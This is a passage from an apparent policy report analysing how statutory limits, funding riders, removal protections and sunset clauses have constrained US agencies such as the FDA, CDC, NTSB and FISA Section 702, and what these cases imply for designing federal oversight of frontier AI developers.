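In August 1996 the FDA announced that it had authority over cigarettes. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". The agency reasoned that nicotine fits this description and that a cigarette is a device for delivering it. Its new rules, meant to keep children from starting to smoke, barred sales to anyone under 18 and restricted vending machines and advertising. Congress had not voted on any of this, and FDA officials had told it for decades that the agency had no authority over ordinary cigarettes.

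Tobacco companies, retailers and advertisers sued the FDA, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000) the Supreme Court ruled for them by 5 to 4. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor started from the FDA's finding that tobacco kills more than 400,000 Americans a year. The act requires the agency to keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market, so if the act covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them. But since 1965 Congress had passed six laws on matters such as warning labels, all written on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. O'Connor concluded that Congress had kept tobacco out of the FDA's hands, and that it would not have delegated so important a decision "in so cryptic a fashion".

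The weakest step in Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's argument is the claim that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes if it had authority over them. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that the agency could choose a milder remedy, since a sudden ban might drive addicted smokers to a black market. He also thought that the act's definition plainly covered nicotine and that regulating it served the act's purpose of protecting health. On Breyer's reading, the FDA was taking up a duty it had neglected, which is not scope creep, while O'Connor thought it was expanding its remit without asking Congress.

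Congress settled the matter openly in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the FDA power over the contents and marketing of cigarettes and over new tobacco products. The act dealt with O'Connor's problem by replacing the test of safety, which no cigarette could pass, with a test of what is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". It also bars the agency from issuing a rule "banning all cigarettes" or all tobacco products of several other listed types, or requiring makers to cut nicotine "to zero".

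If the FDA tried to ban cigarettes, any manufacturer could cite those words in court the same day. The agency has not tried, so the limit has held without a direct test. It came close to the limit in January 2025, when it proposed capping nicotine at 0.7 milligrams per gram of tobacco, compared with about 17 in a typical cigarette. The cap is above zero, but a manufacturer could fairly argue that it amounts to a ban because the cigarettes would no longer satisfy smokers. The list of protected products also leaves out e-cigarettes, and the FDA has refused applications for more than a million flavoured vaping products.

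The 1996 dispute also left a gap in regulation. Courts can stop an agency from taking a power Congress has not given it, but they cannot make Congress act quickly. For the nine years between the ruling and the act, no federal agency could control what went into a cigarette.

### Doctors and medical devices

The FDA decides which medical products companies may sell, and doctors decide which patients get them. Doctors may also prescribe a product for a use the FDA never reviewed, which is called off-label use. In 1997 Congress wrote part of this division into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024), nothing in the food and drug statute may "limit or interfere with the authority of a health care practitioner" to prescribe any legally marketed device. The same section leaves in place the ban on companies promoting unapproved uses, so it protects doctors more than manufacturers.

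This provision mentions only devices, not drugs, though people often treat it as protecting medical practice in general. The Drug and Device Law Blog describes plaintiffs who relied on it in a dispute over a drug and had to explain away the word "device". Doctors who prescribe drugs off-label have to rely mainly on the FDA's long-standing position that it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

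The main test of this statutory section was a case about electric shock devices. The Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Massachusetts used a device that shocks people with severe disabilities to stop them from hurting themselves or others. In March 2020 the FDA banned such devices for this purpose, while similar ones stayed legal for other uses, such as helping people quit smoking. The centre sued, along with parents and guardians of some of its residents, and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled for them by 2 to 1. The majority held that because the device was still legal for some uses, the FDA could not tell doctors which patients could receive it.

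In December 2022 Congress changed the rule to let the FDA ban a device for a single use. The 1997 wording did not change, but a device banned for one use no longer counts as legally marketed for that use. The Federalist Society's *The FDA & the Practice of Medicine* describes the change as nineteen lines in a spending law of more than 4,100 pages. Congress expanded the FDA's power itself, though few members can have debated it. Joel Zinberg, a physician who discusses the change in the same publication, fears that it may fundamentally alter the prospects for off-label prescribing.

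Doctors have also won without the section's help. During the pandemic the FDA published posts urging people not to take ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, for COVID-19. Three doctors who had prescribed it sued, and in 2023 an appeals court let their case go ahead, reasoning that the FDA may inform the public but has no authority to give medical advice. The FDA settled in 2024 and removed the posts.

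### Gun research

Congress can also withhold money for an activity without changing the agency's powers. In 1996 Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored an appropriations rider providing that none of the CDC's injury-prevention money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control".

The sponsors had grounds for complaint, because a health agency that tries to change opinion on a contested right has gone some way beyond measuring injuries. The CDC had funded a 1993 study which found that keeping a gun at home was associated with nearly three times the risk of being killed there, and the National Rifle Association regarded the agency's work as a campaign against gun owners. In 1994 Mark Rosenberg, who led the CDC's injury work, told the *Washington Post* that he wanted people to come to see guns as they had come to see cigarettes.

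Read literally, the rider still allowed scientists to count shootings, compare households and publish the results. But Congress did not define "advocate or promote", and it moved $2.6 million, the amount the CDC had spent on gun research the year before, to work on brain injuries. Officials took this as a warning against funding gun research.

Suppose a CDC official has money for one more grant and two equally good proposals, one on drownings and one on shootings. If the official funds the drowning study, nobody in Congress will notice. If the official funds the gun study and it finds that some law saves lives, the official may have to explain to a hostile committee why this was not promoting gun control, and the whole injury centre may lose money. The official can avoid these risks by funding the drowning study, and the people the gun study might have saved will never know to complain.

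CDC funding for research on gun injuries fell by 96 percent from the mid-1990s to 2012, according to Mayors Against Illegal Guns, a group that campaigns for gun control. In a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, David Stark and Nigam Shah compared federal research funding with deaths from each leading cause. Over about a decade, gun violence research received $22 million, or 1.6 percent of the amount predicted from the death toll.

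In 2011 Congress extended the rider's wording to the National Institutes of Health. After the school shooting at Sandy Hook, President Obama told the CDC in 2013 to resume research, reasoning that the rider had never forbidden it, but Congress did not provide the money. In 2018 legislators wrote in a statement accompanying a spending law that the CDC may study the causes of gun violence. Congress did not fund the research until December 2019, when it split $25 million between the two agencies, still without changing the rider's wording.

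The ban prevented advocacy, but it also stopped most of the research it permitted. This may have been intended, since some of the ban's supporters would have been glad to see the research end. Dickey later disagreed with them, and in 2012 he and Rosenberg wrote that scientists should study gun violence.

Only the legislators who controlled the CDC's budget could enforce the rider, and they never had to define it. Nobody has a right to a research grant, so a scientist whose proposal failed had little basis to sue. A court case might have helped the researchers, because a ruling on what counts as advocacy would have told officials what research they could safely fund.

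### Findings without decisions

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes, but it cannot ground an aircraft or fine a railway. Congress created the board in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. It moved the board out in 1974 on the grounds, quoted in the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, that no agency can investigate properly "unless it is totally separate and independent" from other agencies. The department regulates transport, so its own failures may have contributed to a crash the board is investigating.

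After an Alaska Airlines flight lost part of its fuselage in January 2024, the National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The board blamed Boeing's training and supervision. It also listed ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a contributing cause, a finding that an office within the FAA would have struggled to write.

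This separation has kept the board's power narrow, although its subjects range widely. In 2013 it urged states to lower the alcohol limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05 percent, but the decision remained with elected legislators. Utah's legislature lowered the limit, and most others did not. A president could not use the board to pressure a company into making an investment or replacing a television presenter, because the board has no approval to withhold. A separate rule keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to dispute the wording. Congress itself has made the larger additions to the board's work, such as commercial space accidents in 2022.

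The board does make some binding decisions. It hears appeals from pilots and sailors when the FAA or the Coast Guard acts against their licences, and in 2025 it received 284 aviation cases.

#### How often recipients comply

The NTSB has issued more than 15,700 recommendations to over 2,470 recipients. It cannot give orders, yet recipients carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. This rate is high partly because the transportation secretary must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

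The figure makes the board look somewhat more effective than it is. It leaves out recommendations that are still open, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* notes that closing one usually takes several years. If recipients never carried out any of the open ones, the rate would drop to roughly two-thirds. The board also judges whether a response was good enough, and the rate counts a change to a maintenance manual the same as a redesign of an airport's airspace.

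Results differ greatly between recipients of NTSB recommendations. The federal rail regulator had acted on only 5 of 81, according to a journalism centre's count reported in Trains' *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air* found that cost and competing priorities had delayed critical aviation improvements for years.

The worst recent case is the collision of an Army helicopter and a passenger jet near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people. The board issued urgent recommendations that March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. It issued 50 more in its final report in January 2026. Six months later, Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy*, complained that many of the gaps behind the collision remained. The Senate and the House had passed different bills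 in response, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*, but neither had become law that summer.

A review body with no decision-making power cannot abuse a veto, but it also has no veto to use when a regulator ignores a known danger.

### How far old words can stretch

Every limit so far depends on the wording Congress chose. Agencies also claim new powers under old statutory language that doesn't mention the subject, as the FDA did with nicotine. The Supreme Court has since made this harder in two ways.

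#### Major questions

The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limit pollution from existing power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had mostly taken "system" to mean equipment or working methods at the plant. In the Clean Power Plan of 2015, it also included shifting production to other plants. A coal plant could not meet the plan's limits just by running more cleanly, so its owner would have to generate less or pay for gas, wind or solar power. The EPA expected coal's share of American electricity to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030.

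Coal companies and a group of states sued, and the Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before it took effect. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), six justices rejected the agency's reading. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency claiming a power of vast economic and political significance needs "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the text. Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine, and *Brown & Williamson* is one of its main precedents.

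Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that Congress had chosen a broad word because it could not foresee which methods would work best. She also noted that the industry had beaten the plan's target without the plan, which casts doubt on how drastic it was. The justices disagreed about whether legislators who choose a broad word have settled the question or left it for later.

The major questions doctrine has no fixed measure of what is "major", so judges have a good deal of freedom in applying it. It also applies only to large expansions of agency power. CISA's small disinformation team had no vast economic significance, yet its work was a clearer case of scope creep than the Clean Power Plan.

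#### The end of deference

The other change concerns ordinary disputes. A fisheries law lets the government require some boats to carry observers, who collect data on the catch. The law does not clearly state whether owners of herring boats must pay the observers. Officials decided that the owners must, at an expected cost of up to about $710 a day.

Under a 1984 precedent, *Chevron v. NRDC*, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by 6 to 3. Judges must now use their "independent judgment" to decide what a statute means. They may still give weight to an agency's experience, but they can no longer defer to its reading just because the statute is unclear.

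This removes one of the advantages that a vague charter gave officials, but several remain. The Court left in place earlier rulings that had relied on *Chevron*. It also accepted that Congress may deliberately leave a choice to an agency with words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges can also side with an agency without deferring to it. In July 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island read the fisheries law without deference and upheld the rule on observers.

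Neither doctrine helps much where courts have little to review, as with informal guidance and export controls.

### Protection from dismissal

Other limits concern a body's leaders. In 1914 Congress gave the FTC five members with seven-year terms, whom the president could dismiss only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Dozens of boards have similar clauses, which were meant to let commissioners follow the evidence without fear of losing their jobs over a decision.

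Independence protects a body from politicisation much better than from scope creep. Independent commissioners can widen their remit as easily as anyone else, and perhaps more easily, since no president can restrain them.

#### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited no misconduct and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. Since *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed clauses like the FTC's, which bars the president from removing commissioners without cause, on the theory that the commission's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial" rather than executive.

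The Supreme Court ended that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided 6 to 3 on June 29, 2026. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, that officials who use it act on his behalf, and that he cannot answer for people he may not remove. The FTC does executive work when it makes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. Roberts also doubted that such bodies had ever been truly independent, because officials free from the president's control often become more obedient to Congress.

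Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the Constitution does not mention dismissal and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court’s Reckless Hubris* (2026) accuses Roberts of selecting the history that suited his conclusion. Roberts's concern about accountability is still serious, since voters cannot remove a commissioner who does the job badly.

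The FTC had no Democratic members left when it approved its proposal on ideological bias in AI models two days after the ruling. A Democratic commissioner could not have blocked the proposal but might have published a dissent from inside the agency.

#### What is left of the safeguard

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because of its distinct history. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it kept one of the bank's governors, Lisa Cook, in office while she fights her dismissal. The vote was 5 to 4, according to Ballotpedia. The justices did not decide what happens to certain specialised courts, officials whom agency heads appoint, or bodies without executive power.

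Lower courts and litigants have mostly treated the matter as settled. A dismissed member of the workplace civil rights agency dropped her suit a week later (Olson and Savage, 2026, *Ex-civil rights agency commissioner fired by Trump drops lawsuit*). Three product safety commissioners lost on appeal in September, and a judge closed their case on November 30 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, 2026, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*). The position of lower-ranking officials is less clear. Wagner (2026) reported in December that a fired immigration judge's suit may go ahead (*Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

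The NTSB is the most telling case because it was the best candidate for the exception for bodies without executive power. In May 2025 the White House dismissed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in a short email that gave no reason. Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025) argued that board members exercise no substantial executive power. Judge Dabney Friedrich rejected the argument and dismissed the case on October 31, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. The board's power over pilots' licences may have counted against Brown, since *Slaughter* treats judging cases inside an agency as executive work. This is one trial judge's ruling, but if it stands, little will remain of the exception.

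In March 2026 the White House had also dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican member. Inman denied the White House's allegations against him and told reporters that his removal was a "political hit job", according to Fortune (2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes what Congress can still do. It can take powers back from an agency, although the president would probably veto that. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can also require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority, so that at least one member from the other party must agree.

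These substitutes can only stop a body from acting. The NTSB needs three members for a quorum, and after Inman's dismissal it had exactly three until a new member arrived. One more dismissal would have left it unable to adopt a report. Losing a quorum lets every product through if the body must vote to block one, but stops every product if companies need the body's approval first.

Congress therefore probably cannot protect the heads of a new AI testing body from dismissal if that body can block or license models. Members of a purely advisory body would have a better argument for protection, but Brown made a similar argument and lost.

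### Who could enforce each limit

One possible conclusion is that a limit holds when an outsider with standing can sue the agency. The table compares this idea with the limits described here and three from earlier cases.

| Limit | Who could enforce it | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug statute, applied to cigarettes in 1996 | Tobacco companies, in court | Yes |
| Ban on "banning all cigarettes" | Tobacco companies, in court | Yes, though the FDA has not tried |
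| Doctors' freedom to prescribe devices | Clinics and patients, in court | Yes, until Congress changed the law |
| Clean Air Act, applied to the Clean Power Plan | States and coal companies, in court | Yes |
| Ban on censorship by the broadcasting regulator (section 326) | Broadcasters, in court | Mostly not |
| Ban on promoting gun control | Congress, through the budget | Yes, and it stopped permitted research too |
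| NTSB's lack of regulatory power | Nobody needs to | Yes |
| Protection of commissioners from dismissal | The dismissed official, in court | No |
| Limit on new powers in CISA's 2018 act | Social media users, who lacked standing | No |
| Licensing disclaimer in the June 2026 order (section 3(c)) | Nobody | No |

Four of the five limits that an outsider could enforce in court have held, compared with two of the other five. This weakly supports the idea that limits hold better when outsiders can enforce them. There are only ten cases, all well known because something went wrong or somebody sued, so the proportions may not apply to technical bodies in general.

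The gun rider on the CDC's funding held without any help from judges because Congress could punish the agency through its budget. The limits on the NTSB also held without judges, because it had no power to issue orders. Lawsuits are unnecessary where officials depend on a hostile funder or lack the power to overreach.

Broadcasters, by contrast, could sue and did, but the limit still did not protect them. The phrase "banning all cigarettes" leaves judges much less to interpret than "censorship" did. Tobacco companies also needed nothing from the FDA in 1996, so unlike broadcasters they could fight their regulator for four years without fearing that it would later refuse them something.

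That has changed since 2009, because cigarette makers now need the FDA's permission to launch new products. AI developers are already closer to the broadcasters' position. A customer, rather than Anthropic, went to court over the export-control letter of June 2026.

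## Sunset clauses and expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a law, power or agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so officials who want to keep it have to ask. It takes effect even if nobody objects, whereas most limits in a statute protect people only if somebody goes to court, which a company that needs its regulator's goodwill may prefer not to do.

An expiry date can apply to an agency, a power or a single decision. When an agency's charter expires, legislators have to consider everything it does, including jobs it took on without asking them. When only a power expires, the agency survives but has to defend how it used that power. When a decision expires, such as an order to take a product off the market, officials have to show that their reason still holds, so an emergency measure does not become permanent through neglect.

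An expiry date gives each chamber the same leverage over an agency as an expiring budget does in the drift model. But a legislator who has no objection to the agency can use that leverage just as well to get something unrelated in return for a vote.

### State agencies since 1976

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976 after a campaign by the citizens' group Common Cause, and 35 other states had followed by 1981. Under these laws, agencies, especially the boards that license occupations, closed on scheduled dates unless the legislature voted to keep them.

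In 1982 Common Cause counted almost 1,500 sunset reviews. Legislatures had closed nearly one in five of the bodies reviewed, changed about a third and renewed the rest as they were. Most of the closed bodies were small, so closing them saved little. Colorado reportedly spent about $212,000 on its first round of 13 reviews, and closing three boards saved less than $7,000 a year.

A survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney found that a dozen states had repealed or suspended their sunset laws by 1990. Part-time legislators had little time for reviews that rarely closed anything important. Members of the licensed occupations came to hearings, usually to defend their boards, but the public seldom did. It is hard to tell whether the laws reduced total state spending, because states that adopt them may already have legislatures that want to cut it.

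Texas has kept its sunset system since 1977. Its Sunset Advisory Commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews most agencies about every 12 years. By the early 2020s the legislature had abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more, while roughly four in five reviews ended with the agency continuing. The commission estimates that its reviews have saved or raised about $1 billion since the early 1980s, many times their cost. But the commission is assessing its own work, and its estimate relies on forecasts made when the bills passed.

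The Texas sunset law addresses scope creep directly. Reviewers must identify anything an agency does beyond the tasks in its statute, find out what authority it has for doing so, and judge whether the activity is needed. Few other legislatures ask these questions on a schedule. Legislators can easily add new powers to the bill that renews an agency, so a review may end in expansion, but at least the legislature will have voted for it.

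In 2017 Texas's sunset system nearly closed the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's doctors, although hardly anyone wanted it closed. The board was due to expire along with several others that license therapists and social workers. Legislators failed to pass a routine extension in the regular session, partly because the lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, wanted to use it as leverage for other bills, including one on which public toilets transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to save the boards.

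### Surveillance under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American intelligence agencies collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. A special court instead approves the procedures for up to a year at a time. The programme had 232,432 targets in 2021 (Liu, 2023, *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*). It also collects messages from Americans who write to those targets. In the year to November 2021, the FBI ran as many as 3.4 million searches using Americans' names, addresses or other identifiers.

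Congress set an expiry date for Section 702 when it passed the law in 2008 and a new one at every renewal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The table shows how each renewal affected the scope of the power.

| Renewal | Length | Narrower | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Five years | No change | No change |
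| 2018 | Six years | Notice to Congress before collecting messages merely "about" a target; court order for some FBI searches in criminal cases | No major addition |
| December 2023 | Four months | No change | No change |
| April 2024 | Two years | Complete ban on "about" collection; more checks on FBI searches | Drug trafficking added to foreign intelligence; more companies must help |
| April 2026 | Ten days, then 45 days | No change | No change |

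The rules on "about" collection are the clearest success. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected messages that only mentioned a target's address, and for technical reasons this brought in tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. The agency stopped in 2017, the year the law was due to expire. The deadline may have encouraged it to stop, although the NSA cited intelligence value and privacy as its reasons. Congress restricted the practice the next year and banned it in 2024.

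The 2018 rule on FBI searches failed. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice and a leading critic of the programme, testified to Congress that the FBI never complied with the rule during the six years it was in force. A renewal is an opportunity to add a limit, but someone still has to enforce it.

The 2024 renewal also shows how a deadline can help a power grow. The surveillance court had refused to let the Justice Department stretch the legal definition of a communications provider to cover newer technology, as a senator explained in the Congressional Record (2024), so the department needed Congress to change the law. In the renewal, Congress widened the definition to include any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except for places such as homes and restaurants.

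But senators made that decision in a hurry. They passed the bill by 60 to 34 in the early hours of April 20, just after the power had technically lapsed, and rejected an amendment that would have required a warrant for searches about Americans. According to Lawfare, Senate leaders were expected to revisit the new definition in the following months. Legislators who object to one clause of a renewal find it hard to vote against the bill when the programme would otherwise end that night. In 2024, such legislators got a two-year term in exchange for their votes, which the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes as the shortest extension Congress had ever given.

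#### The 2026 deadline

That term ended on April 20, 2026. The House rejected both a five-year renewal and the 18-month renewal President Trump had demanded, so Congress extended the power by ten days (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal that included an unrelated ban on central bank digital currencies, a form of government-issued electronic money. The Senate dropped that bill, according to Fox News. Hours before the new deadline, Congress agreed to another 45-day extension, which the House passed by 261 to 111 (Michigan Public, 2026).

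The Section 702 surveillance power lapsed on June 12, for the first time since Congress created it. Democrats had refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to Trump, was about to become acting director of national intelligence. Trump tied the extension to election legislation, according to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension*. Neither dispute was about the scope of the surveillance.

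The lapse has not stopped any collection so far. The surveillance court had approved another year of it in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire. When Yahoo refused in 2008 to obey a directive issued under an earlier law that had lapsed, the court ordered it to comply, according to the Brennan Center. The campaign group Demand Progress had therefore told congressional offices in an April memo, *The April 20 FISA deadline is Fake* (2026), that the deadline was "real for the statute" but not for the programme.

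The current approval expires on March 17, 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore the law. In early December legislators were still arguing over whether to attach the restoration to the annual defence bill and whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

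Senator Ron Wyden, who has long sought a warrant requirement, told The Intercept that he had never felt so close to real reform. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) also reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. Collection continues for nine months after the lapse, which has helped reformers hold out for a better law without anyone plausibly accusing them of blinding the intelligence agencies. The delay may also have made it easier to risk the lapse.

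### The independent counsel

An expiry date ended the independent counsel law when it had few defenders left. Congress passed the law in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to let outside prosecutors investigate senior officials. The attorney general applied to a panel of judges, who chose the prosecutor and defined the investigation. The law ran for about five years at a time.

In 1994 Kenneth Starr, an independent counsel, took over the investigation of Whitewater, an Arkansas land deal involving President Clinton and his wife. By 1998 he was investigating whether Clinton had lied under oath about an affair with a White House intern. The attorney general had asked a panel of judges to approve the expansion, as the law required. Congress had allowed independent counsels to widen their investigations and had given them no fixed budget or deadline, so they could legally pursue one person for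 years.

Republicans had objected to the independent counsel law when it was used to investigate Reagan administration officials over arms sales to Iran, and it lapsed in December 1992. Congress revived it in 1994. By 1999 Democrats had suffered from it too, the Justice Department opposed renewal, and even Kenneth Starr, himself an independent counsel, testified against it. Because the law expired on its own on June 30, 1999, members of Congress who might have feared voting to repeal an anti-corruption law did not have to.

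As with Section 702, work already under way continued. The independent counsel appointed in 1995 to investigate Henry Cisneros, a former housing secretary, did not close the office until 2006, although Cisneros had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 1999.

Section 702 had also produced years of documented violations, yet Congress renewed it repeatedly until a dispute over other matters got in the way. The two powers probably fared differently because of who depended on them. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to Michigan Public, while by 1999 hardly anybody in Washington still needed independent counsels. Whether a power is renewed at its expiry date depends on whether it has enough supporters, which is only loosely related to whether officials have kept within its purpose.

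### Chemical plants without inspectors

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards lapsed despite having many supporters. The programme began in 2007 and required companies that held dangerous amounts of any of about 300 chemicals, such as chlorine, to report them to the Department of Homeland Security. The riskiest sites, more than 3,000 of them, needed an approved security plan. CISA, the agency whose work on false election claims was controversial, ran the inspections.

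In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme. In the Senate, Rand Paul objected to passing the bill without a full debate, and the authority expired on July 28. CISA's inspectors lost their right to enter the plants. They had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month, roughly a third of which found at least one security gap. The agency also stopped checking the names of people with access to the chemicals, about 9,000 a month, against the government's list of suspected terrorists.

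Two years later, Congress had still not renewed the programme. At the old rate, inspectors would have made about 3,800 visits in that time and found security gaps on more than 1,200 of them. Some plants no doubt kept up their security anyway, but without inspections the government cannot tell which ones. Even the industry's main trade association had asked Congress to renew the programme, partly because companies cannot check employees against the terrorist list themselves.

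Nobody had shown that the inspectors had strayed from chemical security, so the deadline corrected no known scope creep. An agency's reputation can also put its useful powers at risk when they come up for renewal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that political objections to CISA have helped delay long-term renewal of a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyberattacks.

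Short terms make accidental lapses more likely. Suppose that at any deadline there is a 10 percent chance that Congress fails to renew a programme that most members support. Over 12 years, a programme with a 12-year term faces that risk once, while one with a three-year term faces it four times and has about a 34 percent chance of lapsing at least once.

### Emergency orders against AI models

An expiry date on a single decision avoids most of this trouble, because the agency can act again if the danger remains. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that would also license private assessors of AI developers, takes this approach. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would require a preliminary determination and end after 45 days. A final order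 would require a written finding and end after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The secretary would have to lift an order early if the risk passed or the developer met the order's conditions.

Neither the export-control letter to Anthropic nor the government's golden share in U.S. Steel had a time limit. Under the FRONTIER Act, a restriction would lapse unless an official again gave written reasons for keeping it. The developer could also demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

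Officials can still pressure developers within these time limits. A provisional order followed by one final order could keep a model off the market for 135 days, and a single renewal would extend that to 225. Anthropic made wide-ranging promises after 18 days, before a 45-day limit would have helped it, so expiry dates protect developers mainly against orders that officials have forgotten or can no longer justify.

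A renewal also has to involve a real decision. If officials can copy the previous finding and change the date, the deadline adds paperwork but does little to restrain them. Requiring new test results for each renewal would help, especially if the office that ran the tests had to sign them.

The nine sections in the summary include no general sunset clause. If the bill passed in that form, the duties it places on developers and the power to issue emergency orders would continue until Congress repealed them.

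### The three-year draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to hire licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) to audit them. These duties would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, as would CAISI's statutory charter and a ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The draft's whistleblower protections had no expiry date.

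The three-year term could have left only about two years of audits, because developers would have had up to a year to publish their first plans and arrange their first audits. If the act had become law on January 1, 2027, the first audits could have come as late as January 2028, with others every six months until the duties ended on January 1, 2030, or about four rounds in all. CAISI's director would have had to report to Congress on incidents and audits by January 1 each year from 2028, so Congress would have had one report based on audits before a second came due on the day the law expired.

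The short term would also have encouraged delay, because a developer that disputed a new rule in the second year could have sued and hoped that the rule would expire before the court ruled. An IVO would have had to hire engineers and build secure facilities for a market that might disappear in two years. Some good candidates would probably not have applied, and the shortage of auditors could then have become an argument against renewal.

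#### Who would gain from a lapse

Expiry would free the big developers from audits and from penalties of up to $1 million a day, but it would also remove the federal law that blocked state rules. California, New York and Illinois could presumably go back to enforcing their own laws on frontier models, and other states could add more. Because the draft tied the audits and penalties to the block on state rules, which developers wanted, it gave them a reason to support renewal and gave supporters of strict rules less reason to fear the deadline.

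The ban on state laws would apparently have begun at enactment, up to a year before the main federal duties, so developers would have had three years of protection in return for two years of audits. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release.

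CAISI would have lost the most if its section of the act had ended. The office could have survived as it does now, under the commerce secretary's instructions, but without its statutory duties or its power to license auditors. The same section barred the government from publishing information that developers had shared voluntarily, or using it to regulate them. Lawyers would have had to argue over whether those protections still covered secrets that a company had already handed over, so a careful company might have shared less in the section's final year.

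### Expiry and a risk that grows

A sunset clause suits a power that answers a temporary problem, such as a shortage or a war. Supporters can also recommend one when nobody knows whether a law will work, as with AI legislation. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) argues that the expiry of Section 702 gives Congress an opening to take an active part in oversight. An AI testing law passed in 2027 would almost certainly need changes by 2030, because the tests, the dangers and perhaps the developers would be different.

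But AI models keep getting more capable, so a lapse would probably cause more harm than the law prevented when it was new. If models keep improving as fast as they did in the British institute's network tests during 2026, the start of 2030 would be a bad time for auditors to lose their right to see developers' records over a dispute between two parties about an appointment.

Legislators could get most of the benefit of expiry dates with less danger by setting them separately for each part of the law. Orders against particular models could end within weeks, as in the FRONTIER Act, because officials can renew them quickly if the danger is real. A power to block models could last a few years. The duty to let testers examine models could continue without an end date, because it restricts developers much less and is hard to rebuild once the staff have left. Congress could require an outside review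 of it every three years that covers, as in Texas, any activities beyond the statute. If legislators insisted on ending the testing as well, they could copy Section 702's transition rule and let existing audits and protections for confidential information run for another year.

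## Capability definitions and thresholds

A sunset clause makes officials reconsider a mandate every few years, but a definition limits them constantly because it determines which products they may examine. Britain's 1909 cinema act covered only inflammable film, so councils had no authority over halls that showed only safety film until Parliament extended the act in 1952.

That definition worked because anyone could tell the two kinds of film apart with a match. There is no comparable test for "national security" or "public interest", so the committee on foreign takeovers and the broadcasting regulator could decide for themselves how broadly to interpret those terms.

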